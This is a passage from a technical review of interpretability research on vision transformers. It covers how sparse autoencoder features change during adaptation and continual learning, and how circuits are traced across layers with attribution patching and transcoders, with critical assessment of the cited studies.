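High-norm tokens can distort an SAE. If the SAE reconstructs every token with the same relative error, a vector ten times as long contributes 100 times as much to the squared loss. Unless the researcher rescales the vectors first, the 2% of tokens with high norms would then account for about two thirds of the total loss. With BatchTopK, they could also leave fewer active features for ordinary patches. A feature that fires on these tokens might look like a detector for sky or blank walls when it carries information about the main object elsewhere in the image.

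The second finding comes from *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025). During very long training, the model continued to improve at classifying whole images but got worse at tasks that need accurate patch features, such as marking the outline of an object. The researchers countered this with a loss called Gram anchoring:

$$L = \big\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \big\|_F^2 .$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the current patch vectors of an image, scaled to length one, and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier checkpoint with better patch features. Each product contains the similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss therefore preserves which patches resemble each other but lets all the vectors rotate together, since a shared rotation leaves every similarity unchanged.

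Patch features might look less local or disappear in an SAE trained on late checkpoints, even while CLS features are stable. Neither result would show what happened to individual features, which may have faded, spread to other patches or become harder for an SAE to separate.

### Which claims hold in ViTs?

The table marks a claim as supported if at least one study measured it in a ViT and the result agrees. Persistence has two rows because how long a feature lasts is separate from how much the network depends on it.

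| Claim | Evidence from other models | Status in ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Features reorganize most early in training | Stecher and colleagues found far more births in the first 1,000 steps than in the next 9,000 | Supported in ViT-Tiny, though the falling learning rate contributes |
| Simple features form before complex ones | Fel and colleagues found a moderate correlation in a ResNet; token features precede concepts in language models | Untested for simple visual features such as colours and edges |
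| Broad features form before narrow ones | Contradicted by the token detectors of Bayazit and colleagues | Supported for class-specific features in ViT-Tiny and in the scaffolding preprint |
| Early features persist | Some broad features last through most of Pythia's training | Supported for some early-layer features, contradicted for many in middle and deep layers |
| Persistent features carry the computation | Clearest in Pythia-410M; in Pythia-160M, it depends on features for text encoding | Untested |
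| Features move towards the input | Important features become simpler in a ResNet, but nobody matched them between epochs | Supported in ViT-Tiny; untested in self-supervised ViTs and for patch tokens |

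## What happens to features when a trained model learns something new?

A trained ViT can learn a new task by forming new features, changing existing ones, or connecting existing features to new outputs. When researchers adapt CLIP with a few extra tokens, it mostly connects existing features to new classes. Retraining all of CLIP's weights changes its internal vectors much more, although CLIP can learn the same task without such large changes. In a small ViT that learned several tasks in a row, the features that mattered for old tasks became weaker.

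### Adapting CLIP with frozen weights

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP's features before and after adaptation with MaPLe. MaPLe freezes all of CLIP's weights and trains a few extra tokens, inserted at the input and in the first few layers of both the image and text networks. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with a text vector for each class name, so MaPLe can change both the image vectors and the text vectors that serve as their readouts.

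Lim and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 features, PatchSAE, on CLS and patch tokens from near the end of the unadapted CLIP. They then applied it unchanged to the adapted versions, which avoids having to match features between two dictionaries. For each class, they counted how many patches activate each feature. They then checked whether the most frequent features (roughly the top 50) had already been frequent before adaptation or outside the top 100.

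The table shows five of the eleven datasets, for the classes used in the adaptation. The feature counts are normalised averages per class, so only their proportions matter.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Frequent before and after | Newly frequent | No longer frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.6% | 81.1% | 10.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
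| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 |

Adapting CLIP with MaPLe raised accuracy on Flowers102 by 32 points but hardly changed the list of frequent features. To test whether the adapted network uses the same features differently, Lim and colleagues kept only the most frequent features for each class, rebuilt the layer's vectors from them, and ran the rest of the network to classify the images. With the same number of features, MaPLe classified better than CLIP, and selecting the features with one network or the other made little difference.

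They conclude that "the majority" of the gain comes from new connections between existing features and the classes, but they don't calculate a share. The feature counts support this conclusion for nine of the eleven datasets, where at most about 2% of the counted features were newly frequent. The exceptions are DTD, with about 15%, and EuroSAT, with more than a third. On EuroSAT, features for aerial views in general were frequent before and after adaptation, while some features for particular kinds of land became frequent only afterwards.

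Even on EuroSAT, the newly frequent features are not necessarily new. PatchSAE learned its dictionary from the unadapted CLIP, so it has no unit for a feature that adaptation creates. Such a feature would show up as reconstruction error or as a mixture of old features. Lim and colleagues repeated the masking test with an SAE trained on an adapted network and got similar results, but that network was adapted to ImageNet, where accuracy had risen by only four points. Their counts also don't measure how strongly a feature fires above a threshold, so a feature that doubled in strength could look unchanged.

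*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* tests the reuse of an SAE more directly, using LoRA, which adds small trainable updates to the frozen weight matrices. As the images became less like ImageNet's, the reconstructions of an SAE trained on the original CLIP got worse and its features became less selective for particular classes. The evidence for remapping is therefore strongest for datasets of ordinary photographs, such as Flowers102, and weakest for EuroSAT, where the features appeared to change most.

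Adaptation can also make a network worse at something without changing its features much. Lim and colleagues adapted CLIP to half of the classes in a dataset of car models. Its accuracy on the other half fell from 66.5% to 60.6%, although the features often active for those classes were almost the same as before.

### Retraining all the weights

Lim and colleagues left full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, to future work. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied it for the same CLIP architecture in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained a TopK SAE on the final image vectors of the original CLIP and applied it to versions fine-tuned on ImageNet in different ways.

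| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Share of features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change | 82.8% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with an SAE penalty | 82.9% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the vectors less accurately than predicting their average every time would. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts, but the results don't establish this, because an old SAE can also fail to detect features that still exist but have rotated. The low centered kernel alignment (CKA) rules out a simple rotation of the whole space, but the same features could still be present with different relative strengths.

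Morelli and colleagues also report a result that suggests much of the old information survived. After ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP still classified 63.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly using the original text vectors, compared with 68.2% before. If most features had disappeared or rotated away from their readouts, accuracy should have fallen much further. The image vectors may have changed mainly in directions perpendicular to these text vectors, which would disrupt the SAE's output but leave the ranking of the classes intact. However, the 63.6% comes from an earlier paper, so it may not describe exactly the network whose features they measured.

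Their own method, SAE-FT, adds a penalty that discourages new features. If $\Delta x$ is the change in an image's vector, $\Delta z$ the change in its sparse code, and $z^0$ the code from the original CLIP, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1 \|\Delta x - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta z\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{c} \sum_{i:\ z^0_i = 0} |z_i| ,$$

where $c$ is the number of features. The first term is large when the old dictionary can't express the change. The second is large when the image activates features that were inactive before. Neither term directly penalises a change in the strength of a feature that was already active.

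In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. Its strongest feature represented schooners, and its second strongest represented pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the order was reversed and the network classified the image correctly.

With this restriction, CLIP reached 82.9% on ImageNet, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that CLIP's existing features are enough to learn ImageNet's classes well, even though ordinary fine-tuning changes its vectors considerably. The result doesn't show what unrestricted training does with those features.

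This result also isn't evidence that the SAE found the right units, because a simple penalty on any change to the vectors reached 82.8%. With that penalty, the vectors were almost unchanged according to CKA and reconstruction error, yet a third of the features were lost, which shows how sensitive the last column of the table is. Many of the lost features had probably been close to the TopK cutoff, where a small change can swap one feature for another.

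### Two ways to lose a feature

A network trained on one task often becomes much worse at it after learning another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Masip and colleagues describe it in terms of individual features. Training on a new task can rotate a feature's vector or change its length, and either change can cause two kinds of damage. The feature may lose allocated capacity, a measure of how little it overlaps with other features. Or it may keep its capacity but be misread, because the readout is still tuned to its old direction or strength.

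Suppose two features are stored at $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (0, 1)$, and the readout for the first is $(1, 0)$. If the whole layer rotates by 60 degrees, the vectors become $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.87, 0.5)$. They are still perpendicular, so both features keep their full capacity, but the old readout now returns 0.5 times the first feature minus 0.87 times the second. Rotating the readout by the same 60 degrees makes it return only the first feature again, at full strength.

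Now suppose only the first vector rotates, to $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the second stays at $(0, 1)$. The two now overlap, so the capacity of each falls from 1 to 0.57. Shrinking a vector, which Masip and colleagues call fading, also lowers its capacity if it overlaps with another. For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5, halving the length of one lowers its capacity from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the other's to 0.94. A feature that overlaps with no other keeps its full capacity at any length above zero.

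Masip and colleagues go too far in stating that later layers can't recover lost capacity and that a perfect linear readout requires a feature to be perpendicular to all others. In the example with overlap, the readout $(2, 0)$ is perpendicular to the second feature, so it still returns the first exactly, although it doubles any noise in its own direction. The loss is generally irreparable for a linear readout only when more features are active than the layer has dimensions, or when the noise is too large.

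### When does a new task damage old features?

In the feature-reader model, a feature that is never active on the new task receives no gradient, so the model forgets least when the new task uses entirely different features. Weight decay removes this protection because it shrinks every weight at each step, whether or not the task uses it. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused feature vector would shrink to 37% of its original length after 100,000 steps.

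The worst case in the theory is a pair of tasks that share features but use them in conflicting ways. Because the features are active, they receive gradients, which push them away from where they are useful for the old task. More readouts make this harder to avoid, because a readout's gradient leaves a feature vector unchanged only if the vector starts and stays perpendicular to that readout. Each additional readout can remove one dimension in which this is possible.

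Masip and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations with 80 features, 20 dimensions and five tasks in sequence. When the tasks had no features in common, there was almost no forgetting. When they shared all features, the result depended on how each task used them:

- If the tasks used the features in the same way, accuracy on old tasks still fell by 21%. A newly trained linear probe lost almost nothing, because the feature vectors had only become longer and the old readouts misread them.
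- If the tasks used them in opposite ways, accuracy fell by 33%, and a new probe also lost 16%.
- If the new task had no use for the old task's features, accuracy fell by 36%, the most of all.

Active but useless features were slightly worse off than features in direct conflict, which differs from the predicted worst case. Masip and colleagues suggest that training on the new task does nothing to preserve them. Features in direct conflict gained length and capacity, yet even a new probe recovered less. The features had moved relative to each other, which mixed signals that the old task needed to keep apart. High capacity for each feature therefore does not guarantee that the old task remains readable.

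Depth makes forgetting worse. In a one-layer encoder, each feature has its own column of weights, but in a two-layer encoder, feature $i$ has the vector $\phi_i = W_2 W_1 e_i$, where $e_i$ selects column $i$ of $W_1$. All features share $W_2$, so training on the new task's features also changes the old ones. In the simulations, deeper encoders forgot even when the tasks shared no features. The old features kept most of their capacity, but their lengths changed and the old readouts no longer fitted them. When the tasks shared features, greater depth made the old features lose much of their capacity.

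A ViT is much closer to the deep encoder than to the shallow one, since all its features share weight matrices across many layers. So the protection that disjoint features have in the simplest model probably doesn't extend to ViTs.

### Five tasks in a small ViT

Masip and colleagues then looked for the same changes in a ViT with six layers and 128 dimensions. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, split into five tasks learned one after another: dog and truck, cat and automobile, horse and bird, frog and deer, and airplane and ship. Each task had its own classification head and 100 epochs of training without weight decay. They repeated the sequence with four random seeds.

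After the last task, they trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints from the end of each of the five tasks. It had 192 features, six of them active per token. They used a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint as its feature vector $\phi_i$ there. For each task, they scored every feature by multiplying how well it predicts the label by how strongly the head relies on it, and selected the top five. They followed these features through the later tasks, tracking their lengths, their overlap with other features and their alignment with the original head.

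Accuracy on each task dropped as the ViT learned new ones. In the last layer, the overlap between features stayed largely stable, but the important features became shorter and less aligned with the old heads. After the second task, however, the features from the first became longer. Dogs and trucks resemble cats and automobiles, and the two tasks used their features in similar ways.

Masip and colleagues tested how much of the forgetting came from readouts no longer lining up with the features. For each old task, they built a new head from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only rotated away from their readouts, this head should have restored the accuracy. It did so only for the first task and helped the others marginally. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting and also explains most of the lost alignment.

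The failure of this head is weaker evidence of lost information than it seems. By the paper's definition, a feature that fades without overlapping more with others is still readable, and a head with larger weights could compensate for the shorter vectors. The head also relied on simple dot products with the crosscoder's atoms, which are rarely the best linear readout when features overlap. A better test would be to train a new linear probe, like the one in the paper's simulations, on images from the old tasks. Until someone does, we don't know how much information the ViT lost and how much it still represented in a form that neither head could use.

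The crosscoder uses one shared code for all five checkpoints, so some of the measured fading could be a change in what the features respond to. A feature can also appear active on new images only because an early checkpoint represents it.

The results also depended on the layer and the type of head. In the two earlier layers examined, features gained length and capacity during training, whereas previous research had found that such layers mostly stay stable. When all tasks shared a single ten-class head, feature lengths and alignment fell less sharply, but overlap became more of a problem. With a shared head, the old classes are always wrong answers for the new images, so training also pushes active features away from the readouts of the old classes.

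The case study shows that researchers can measure fading and misalignment in a real ViT, and the behaviour of the first task fits the prediction for similar tasks. But the study tests few of the theory's other claims. All the tasks shared active features, so the study had no best case for comparison. The researchers did not vary the ViT's depth or add weight decay. Each task also had its own head, which makes it unclear what a conflict between tasks means. Swapping which of two classes comes first reverses the sign of every feature's contribution without changing the task, and a new head can learn either version equally well. The simulated tasks had separate readouts too, so it is unclear why using features in opposite ways caused more forgetting in the simulations than using them in identical ways.

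Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that another crosscoder might find different features. Several of the important features they found responded to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. These features help distinguish dogs from trucks, but we may learn little from them about how a ViT trained on richer data forgets.

### Holding features in place

If changes in the representation cause forgetting, preventing them should reduce it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) tried this on a much larger, pretrained ViT-B/16. After each of ten tasks, they trained an SAE on the vectors of 500 stored images. For each image, they found the directions in which a small change to its vector would alter the SAE's code most. During later tasks, they penalized changes to the stored images' vectors along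 those directions.

On CIFAR-100, the network's average accuracy after the tenth task was 27.6% when training used only the penalty from the most recent task. Keeping the penalties from all earlier tasks raised this to 51.4%. Also training on the stored images and their labels raised it to 76.0%, about 12 points above the best conventional method tested, although that method stored less data.

The improvement from 27.6% to 51.4% is fairly direct evidence that changes in the representation contribute to forgetting in a pretrained ViT. The further rise to 76.0% is consistent with the readouts also needing to be updated, but training on stored images updates the features and readouts together, so their effects can't be separated.

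It is also unclear whether individual sparse features matter here. The SAEs in the main experiments had fewer features than the vectors had dimensions, and Faber and colleagues don't claim that the protected directions correspond to single concepts. On CIFAR-100, directly penalising changes in the SAE's code gave slightly higher accuracy (78.5%) than protecting the directions, but protecting the directions gave higher accuracy on the other two datasets for the pretrained ViT.

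## How do later layers build on the features of earlier ones?

Later layers of a ViT keep many features from earlier layers and combine others into new ones. For example, features for lines can feed into a feature for curves. Researchers have traced these connections in fully trained networks, mostly by estimating them from gradients. The resulting circuits explain the network's class scores well, but explain the intermediate features less well.

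### Measuring a connection

We can test whether a wheel feature in layer 5 contributes to a car feature in layer 8 by setting the wheel feature to zero, rerunning the remaining layers, and measuring how much the car feature's activation falls. This is a form of activation patching, which means replacing an activation and measuring the effect. The effect is $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$, where $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is its replacement, and $M$ is the quantity we measure.

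This test needs a new run for every feature, and each layer has thousands. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient instead:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a).$$

It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, which is how strongly $M$ responds to a very small change in that activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features in a layer.

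The estimate is exact only if $M$ changes linearly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a curve that flattens out, $M(a) = 1 - e^{-5a}$. Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0 reduces $M$ by 0.993, but the gradient at $a = 1$ is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding the second-order term, which usually makes up most of the error. In this example, the added term would raise the estimate only to 0.118, so the correction isn't enough when the change is large and the curve bends sharply.

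Estimated effects can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections in a language model and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimates were typically about twice the exact effects.

Attention is a likely source of error in gradient-based estimates for ViTs. If a head already gives one patch nearly all its attention, a small change to another patch has almost no effect, although a large change could redirect the head. *AtP* (2024) reduces this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

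### Building a circuit backwards

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses attribution patching to connect SAE features across layers in a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP.

1. Write each token's vector in the residual stream as a sum of SAE features plus an error term, which contains whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The features and error terms are the nodes of the circuit.
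2. Estimate the strength of the connection from each feature $u$ to each feature $d$ in the next layer.
3. Combine the estimates for all tokens, so that each feature appears only once per layer.
4. Select the $k$ features in the last layer that contribute most to the class score. In the layer before, select the $k$ features with the strongest total connection to those already selected, and continue back to the first layer.

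The estimate in step 2 is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. A feature that is inactive more than half the time has a median of zero, so for such features the formula estimates the effect of removing them. Suppose a wheel feature has an activation of 3 and a median of zero. If each unit of it raises a car feature by 0.2, and each unit of the car feature raises the class score by 0.5, the connection has a strength of $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 3 = 0.3$.

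With 197 tokens, each pair of features has 38,809 token pairs to consider. The researchers need only the total over these pairs, so they can sum the later feature over all tokens, weighted by its effect on the class score, and then take a single gradient. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, taking a few seconds per image.

Step 4 ranks a feature by its effect through the features already selected, whereas earlier methods rank it by its total effect through all later features. Suppose feature A has a total effect of 0.5, of which 0.1 passes through the features already selected, and feature B has a total effect of 0.4, of which 0.3 does. Step 4 selects B because it explains more of the circuit found so far, while the earlier methods would prefer A.

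The gradients also need correcting, because attention and normalisation make them noisy in ViTs. The researchers extend LibraGrad, a method that blocks or rescales some of the backward paths, to make the contributions of all the features and a bias term add up exactly to the output. A corrected gradient is no longer the true slope of the class score, so it is better to treat it as a way of dividing credit among the features and to judge it by how well the circuits perform.

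### Why an accurate circuit can have weak links

A circuit is faithful if the network gives much the same class score when only the circuit's features keep their activations and all others take their median values. If $m(C)$ is the score with circuit $C$, $m(G)$ the score with all features and $m(\emptyset)$ the score with none, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)} .$$

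The researchers also tested whether features in the circuit drive one another. They removed the circuit's features at one layer and measured the average percentage drop in the circuit's features at later layers, a score they call causality. The table shows both scores for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Score and circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
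| Faithfulness, selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, selected features, uncorrected gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Faithfulness, selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| Causality, selected features | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

The feature circuits account for the class score much better than circuits of raw neurons chosen in the same way. However, each faithfulness score is an average over circuit sizes, from no features to every feature in the network, so the 94.1% does not apply to the small example circuits, which have three features per layer. Some circuits may also look simpler than they are, because an error term can count as a single node while containing everything the SAE missed.

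A circuit can have high faithfulness and a causality score of about 54% because a network can have more than one source for the same feature. Suppose a wheel feature in the circuit and a container feature outside it each add 1 to a freight-car feature, and the class score stays the same as long as the freight-car feature is at least 1. Keeping only the wheel feature leaves the freight-car feature at 1 and the class score unchanged, so faithfulness is 100%. Removing only the wheel feature lowers the freight-car feature from 2 to 1, so causality is 50%.

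The circuit also includes the last-layer features that contribute most to the class score. Keeping these could preserve much of the score even if the circuit described the earlier layers badly. Removing the whole circuit eliminates nearly all of the score (99.6% to 99.8% on average), but this is unsurprising for the same reason, and we can learn little from it about the connections between layers 2 and 3.

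A competing method, which selects features by their connections between layers without considering the class score, shows the opposite combination. In the researchers' own version of it, causality was equal or slightly higher (54.8% to 57.2%), but faithfulness was only 36.7% to 56.3%. The causality score also averages over very small circuits, whose removal can't have much effect, so a score of 54% doesn't mean that 46% of the connections are wrong. Still, random features score about a third, so the evidence for the internal connections is clearly weaker than the evidence for the output.

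### From lines to curves

The same method can explain a feature instead of a class if $m$ is that feature's activation. One feature in layer 3 of the supervised ViT responds to the upper half of a curve. Its circuit begins in layer 0 with features for contrasts between colours, which feed into a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors then feed into a simpler curve detector in layer 2, which combines with further line detectors to produce the feature in layer 3. Researchers had previously found the same progression from contrast to line to curve in the convolutional network InceptionV1. The circuits for curve features in DINOv2 and CLIP are similar.

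Many connections between layers preserve a feature. For most pairs of adjacent layers, the strongest connections run between features with the most similar directions, as we would expect if the residual stream carries the same feature forward. In the circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for the colour green dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become more specific to round fruit by layer 8. A feature that fires only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and remains through the last layer.

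The researchers cite one case from this circuit as a sign that later layers combine earlier features. Two features in layer 3 connect about equally strongly to one in layer 4, with cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48, and the sum of their vectors has a similarity of 0.62 with it. This is weak evidence, because another layer-3 feature alone has a similarity of 0.68 with the same target. The curve circuit is a better example, since its features respond to recognisably different patterns at each step.

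### Freight cars without graffiti

Circuits can also reveal when a network relies on the wrong feature. Many ImageNet pictures of freight cars contain graffiti, and ViTs can learn to treat graffiti as evidence for a freight car. In the circuit for one such picture, the freight-car feature in layer 10 receives input from features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9. The researchers removed the graffiti feature and did the same for six other classes known to have this problem, such as koalas (eucalyptus leaves) and hummingbirds (bird feeders).

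They then tested how well the class score separates pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading feature. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Removing the features raised the average from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 achieved by a method that analyses all the training images of each class. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

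This is good evidence that the features matter, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it. However, overall accuracy is a weak check for damage to the seven classes, which contain only 350 of the 50,000 validation images. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is about 50 images, and if all of these came from the seven classes, accuracy on those classes would have fallen by about 14 points. The test also doesn't establish that graffiti influences the class score through the freight-car feature, since removing the graffiti features affects every route to the output.

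### What averaging over tokens hides

The method combines all tokens, so it discards where each feature is and which patches influence which others. The circuit for a freight car therefore has the same form whether the wheels are under the container or beside it. Opposite effects can also cancel. For example, if a feature raises another by 0.4 in one patch and lowers it by 0.4 in a second, the total connection is zero.

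The method represents attention only indirectly, through gradients that pass through the attention layers. The strength of a connection therefore includes the effects of attention, but the circuit doesn't show whether attention brought the information from another patch or the feedforward layer computed it in place. For instance, the forehead feature in layer 5 must depend on surrounding patches, but its circuit can't show which ones or why a head attends to them.

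The CLS token is only one of the 197 tokens in these totals, although a classification head may read nothing else. The circuits therefore don't show when information about the object moves from the patches to the CLS token. This limits their use for research on training, because the movement of features in ViT-Tiny may be explained by a shift of this transfer alone to earlier layers. The researchers acknowledge that interactions with the CLS token could be important and leave them to future work.

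### Transcoders

An SAE describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. To connect SAE features across a feedforward layer, one still has to go through the original layer, whose response to a feature depends on everything else in the vector. A transcoder replaces the feedforward layer with a sparse network that predicts its output from its input:

$$z = \phi_k(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

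where $\phi_k$ is the TopK rule. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, as in an SAE, but the decoder vector is now what the feature adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature $s$ to a feature $t$ in a later layer is

$$z_s \times \left(d_s \cdot e_t\right),$$

with $d_s$ the decoder vector of $s$ and $e_t$ the encoder vector of $t$. The activation $z_s$ changes from image to image, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. If it equals 0.3 and the first feature has an activation of 2, the contribution is 0.6. This gives a general rule about two features, whereas a gradient between SAE features describes only one image.

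The rule ignores the normalisation steps and doesn't cover routes through attention, whose weights depend on the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes such routes by freezing the attention weights and normalisation at their values for one input. All the contributions to a feature then add up exactly, but the method doesn't explain why the attention weights have those values. The paper's transcoders are in the language part of Gemma-3-4B, so they don't show how the model's image network forms features.

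Transcoders seem to lose little accuracy compared with SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that, on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], transcoders reconstructed the outputs of feedforward layers about as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly better.

### Transcoders that span several layers

If a feature persists through many layers, separate transcoders tend to learn a new copy of it at each one. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, a cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature contribute directly to the outputs of all later feedforward layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such transcoders on CLIP, with 128 active features per token at each layer. They predict the output of layer $j$ as a sum of contributions from layers up to and including $j$:

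$$\hat{y}_j = c_{0 \to j} + c_{1 \to j} + \dots + c_{j \to j} .$$

The transcoder multiplies the sparse code of layer $i$ by a decoder matrix learned for the layer pair $(i, j)$ to get the contribution $c_{i \to j}$.

One experiment replaced all 12 feedforward layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 with cross-layer transcoders and measured classification accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 80.4% with the original layers, 80.9% with the layers replaced only for the CLS token, and 68.9% with them replaced for all tokens. Ordinary transcoders reached 80.5% and 70.1% in the same two tests, so the extra connections between layers didn't make the replacement more accurate.

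The CLS result doesn't show how much the transcoder contributes, because the patch tokens still went through the original layers and the CLS token could collect their results through attention. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the transcoder with a simple substitute, such as giving every CLS token the average output of each feedforward layer.

What cross-layer transcoders add is a measure of how much each earlier layer contributes. Chatzoudis and colleagues compute it as

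$$C_{i \to j} = \frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat{y}_j}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2},$$

averaged over tokens and images. The scores for one target layer add up to 1. For patch tokens, each layer's output depends mostly on features from that same layer. For the CLS token, the credit is spread across many earlier layers, which the researchers interpret as a gradual collection of information about the image.

Early layers may score high for a simpler reason. The CLS token varies little between images in early layers, so its early features are probably almost constant. Because the transcoder's formula has no constant term, the transcoder could be using these features to supply the average output of later layers. Early layers would then score high even if their features carried no information about the image. Subtracting the average output before computing the scores would distinguish the two explanations.

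The researchers also tested the scores by changing the transcoder's prediction for the last feedforward layer. On the 100 ImageNet classes, removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the contributions from the top four layers gave 80.6%. These results support the ranking for the last layer but don't test it for other layers. They also don't rule out the explanation based on constant features, since removing a constant part of the output can reduce accuracy too.

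### From concrete features to abstract concepts

A ViT can recognise an icon for "angry" even though anger has no shape or colour. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* that it does so through circuits built on concrete features, such as fire and a frowning face. They call these circuits metonymic, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for a related one. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced circuits in CLIP and DINOv2 for 3,000 of the icons.

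Their transcoders approximate CLIP well. The original network gave the intended concept the highest score for 74.3% of the icons, and replacing all 12 feedforward layers with transcoders lowered this only to 72.9%. This result does not show that a handful of features is enough, because each transcoder keeps 1,024 features active per token. That is a small share of its 49,152 features, but more than the 768 dimensions of the space they represent. The ReLU version of ViT-B/16 studied by Li and colleagues had only about 190 active neurons per feedforward layer.

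To measure a feature's importance, Ding and colleagues start with a credit of 1 at the concept's score and pass it back through the circuit. They divide each feature's credit among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. An input contributing 0.6 would receive three times as much as one contributing 0.2, while an input contributing −0.5 would receive nothing. The resulting credit, called MassFlow, is highest in layers 0, 1, 4 and 5. The definition partly explains this pattern, because an early feature can receive credit through all later layers, whereas a feature in the last layer can receive it only directly from the score.

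Features for colours and shapes had the largest share of MassFlow at every depth, but the shares for objects, abstract ideas and text grew in later layers. When an icon included the written word for its concept, CLIP often used a distinct route from simple visual features to text features. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, consistent with that model's training without captions.

Annotators checked the proposed relations by judging 300 links between an important concrete word and its abstract concept. Among the links on which a majority agreed, 45.6% were metonymic, and 74.6% had some specific relation to the concept. Only 22.9% of words paired with the wrong concept had a specific relation to it.

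This comparison is less informative than it seems because of how the features were labelled. The researchers chose each feature's label from the concept's vocabulary, using words for things present in the icon. Icons for "angry" often contain fire and faces, so even an unimportant feature could receive a fitting label. A better control would label random active features from the same icons and check whether their words are less closely related to the concept.

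The interventions provide more direct evidence. Adding noise to features that carry half of the MassFlow made the correct concept about seven times less likely at one of the higher noise levels. As a control, adding noise to the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. However, about 95% of features are inactive for any given icon, so most of the control features were probably inactive. If the noise scales with a feature's contribution, it would barely have changed these inactive features. Active features of similar strength from outside the circuit would make a fairer control.

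The circuits, which average 162 features, also can't produce the answer alone. When Ding and colleagues kept only the circuit's features, the concept's score was about as low as with a random set of the same size. Restoring the most active 4% of the other features brought the score back to 98% of its original value, but not when a random set had replaced the circuit, so the circuit's features are necessary in this test.

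The researchers describe the extra features as a small complement, but whether it is small depends on what the 4% refers to. If it refers to all 589,824 features in the 12 transcoders, the researchers would have restored about 23,600 features, or about four fifths of the roughly 29,500 that are active for a typical icon.

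## Which features do task heads read, and does editing them change the output?

Different task heads on the same ViT rely on different features. In DINOv2, the features that most influence classification mostly differ from those that matter for outlining objects or estimating depth. Removing a feature can change the output in the way its meaning suggests. For example, the output for a picture of a blue jay can change to a similar bird without blue feathers. However, most of the evidence for such edits comes from selected examples.

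It takes separate evidence to show that a feature is present, that a head gives it weight, and that changing it changes the output. A head can give no weight to a feature that is clearly present, and a feature with a large weight may have no effect on the predicted class.

### How a linear head reads a sparse code

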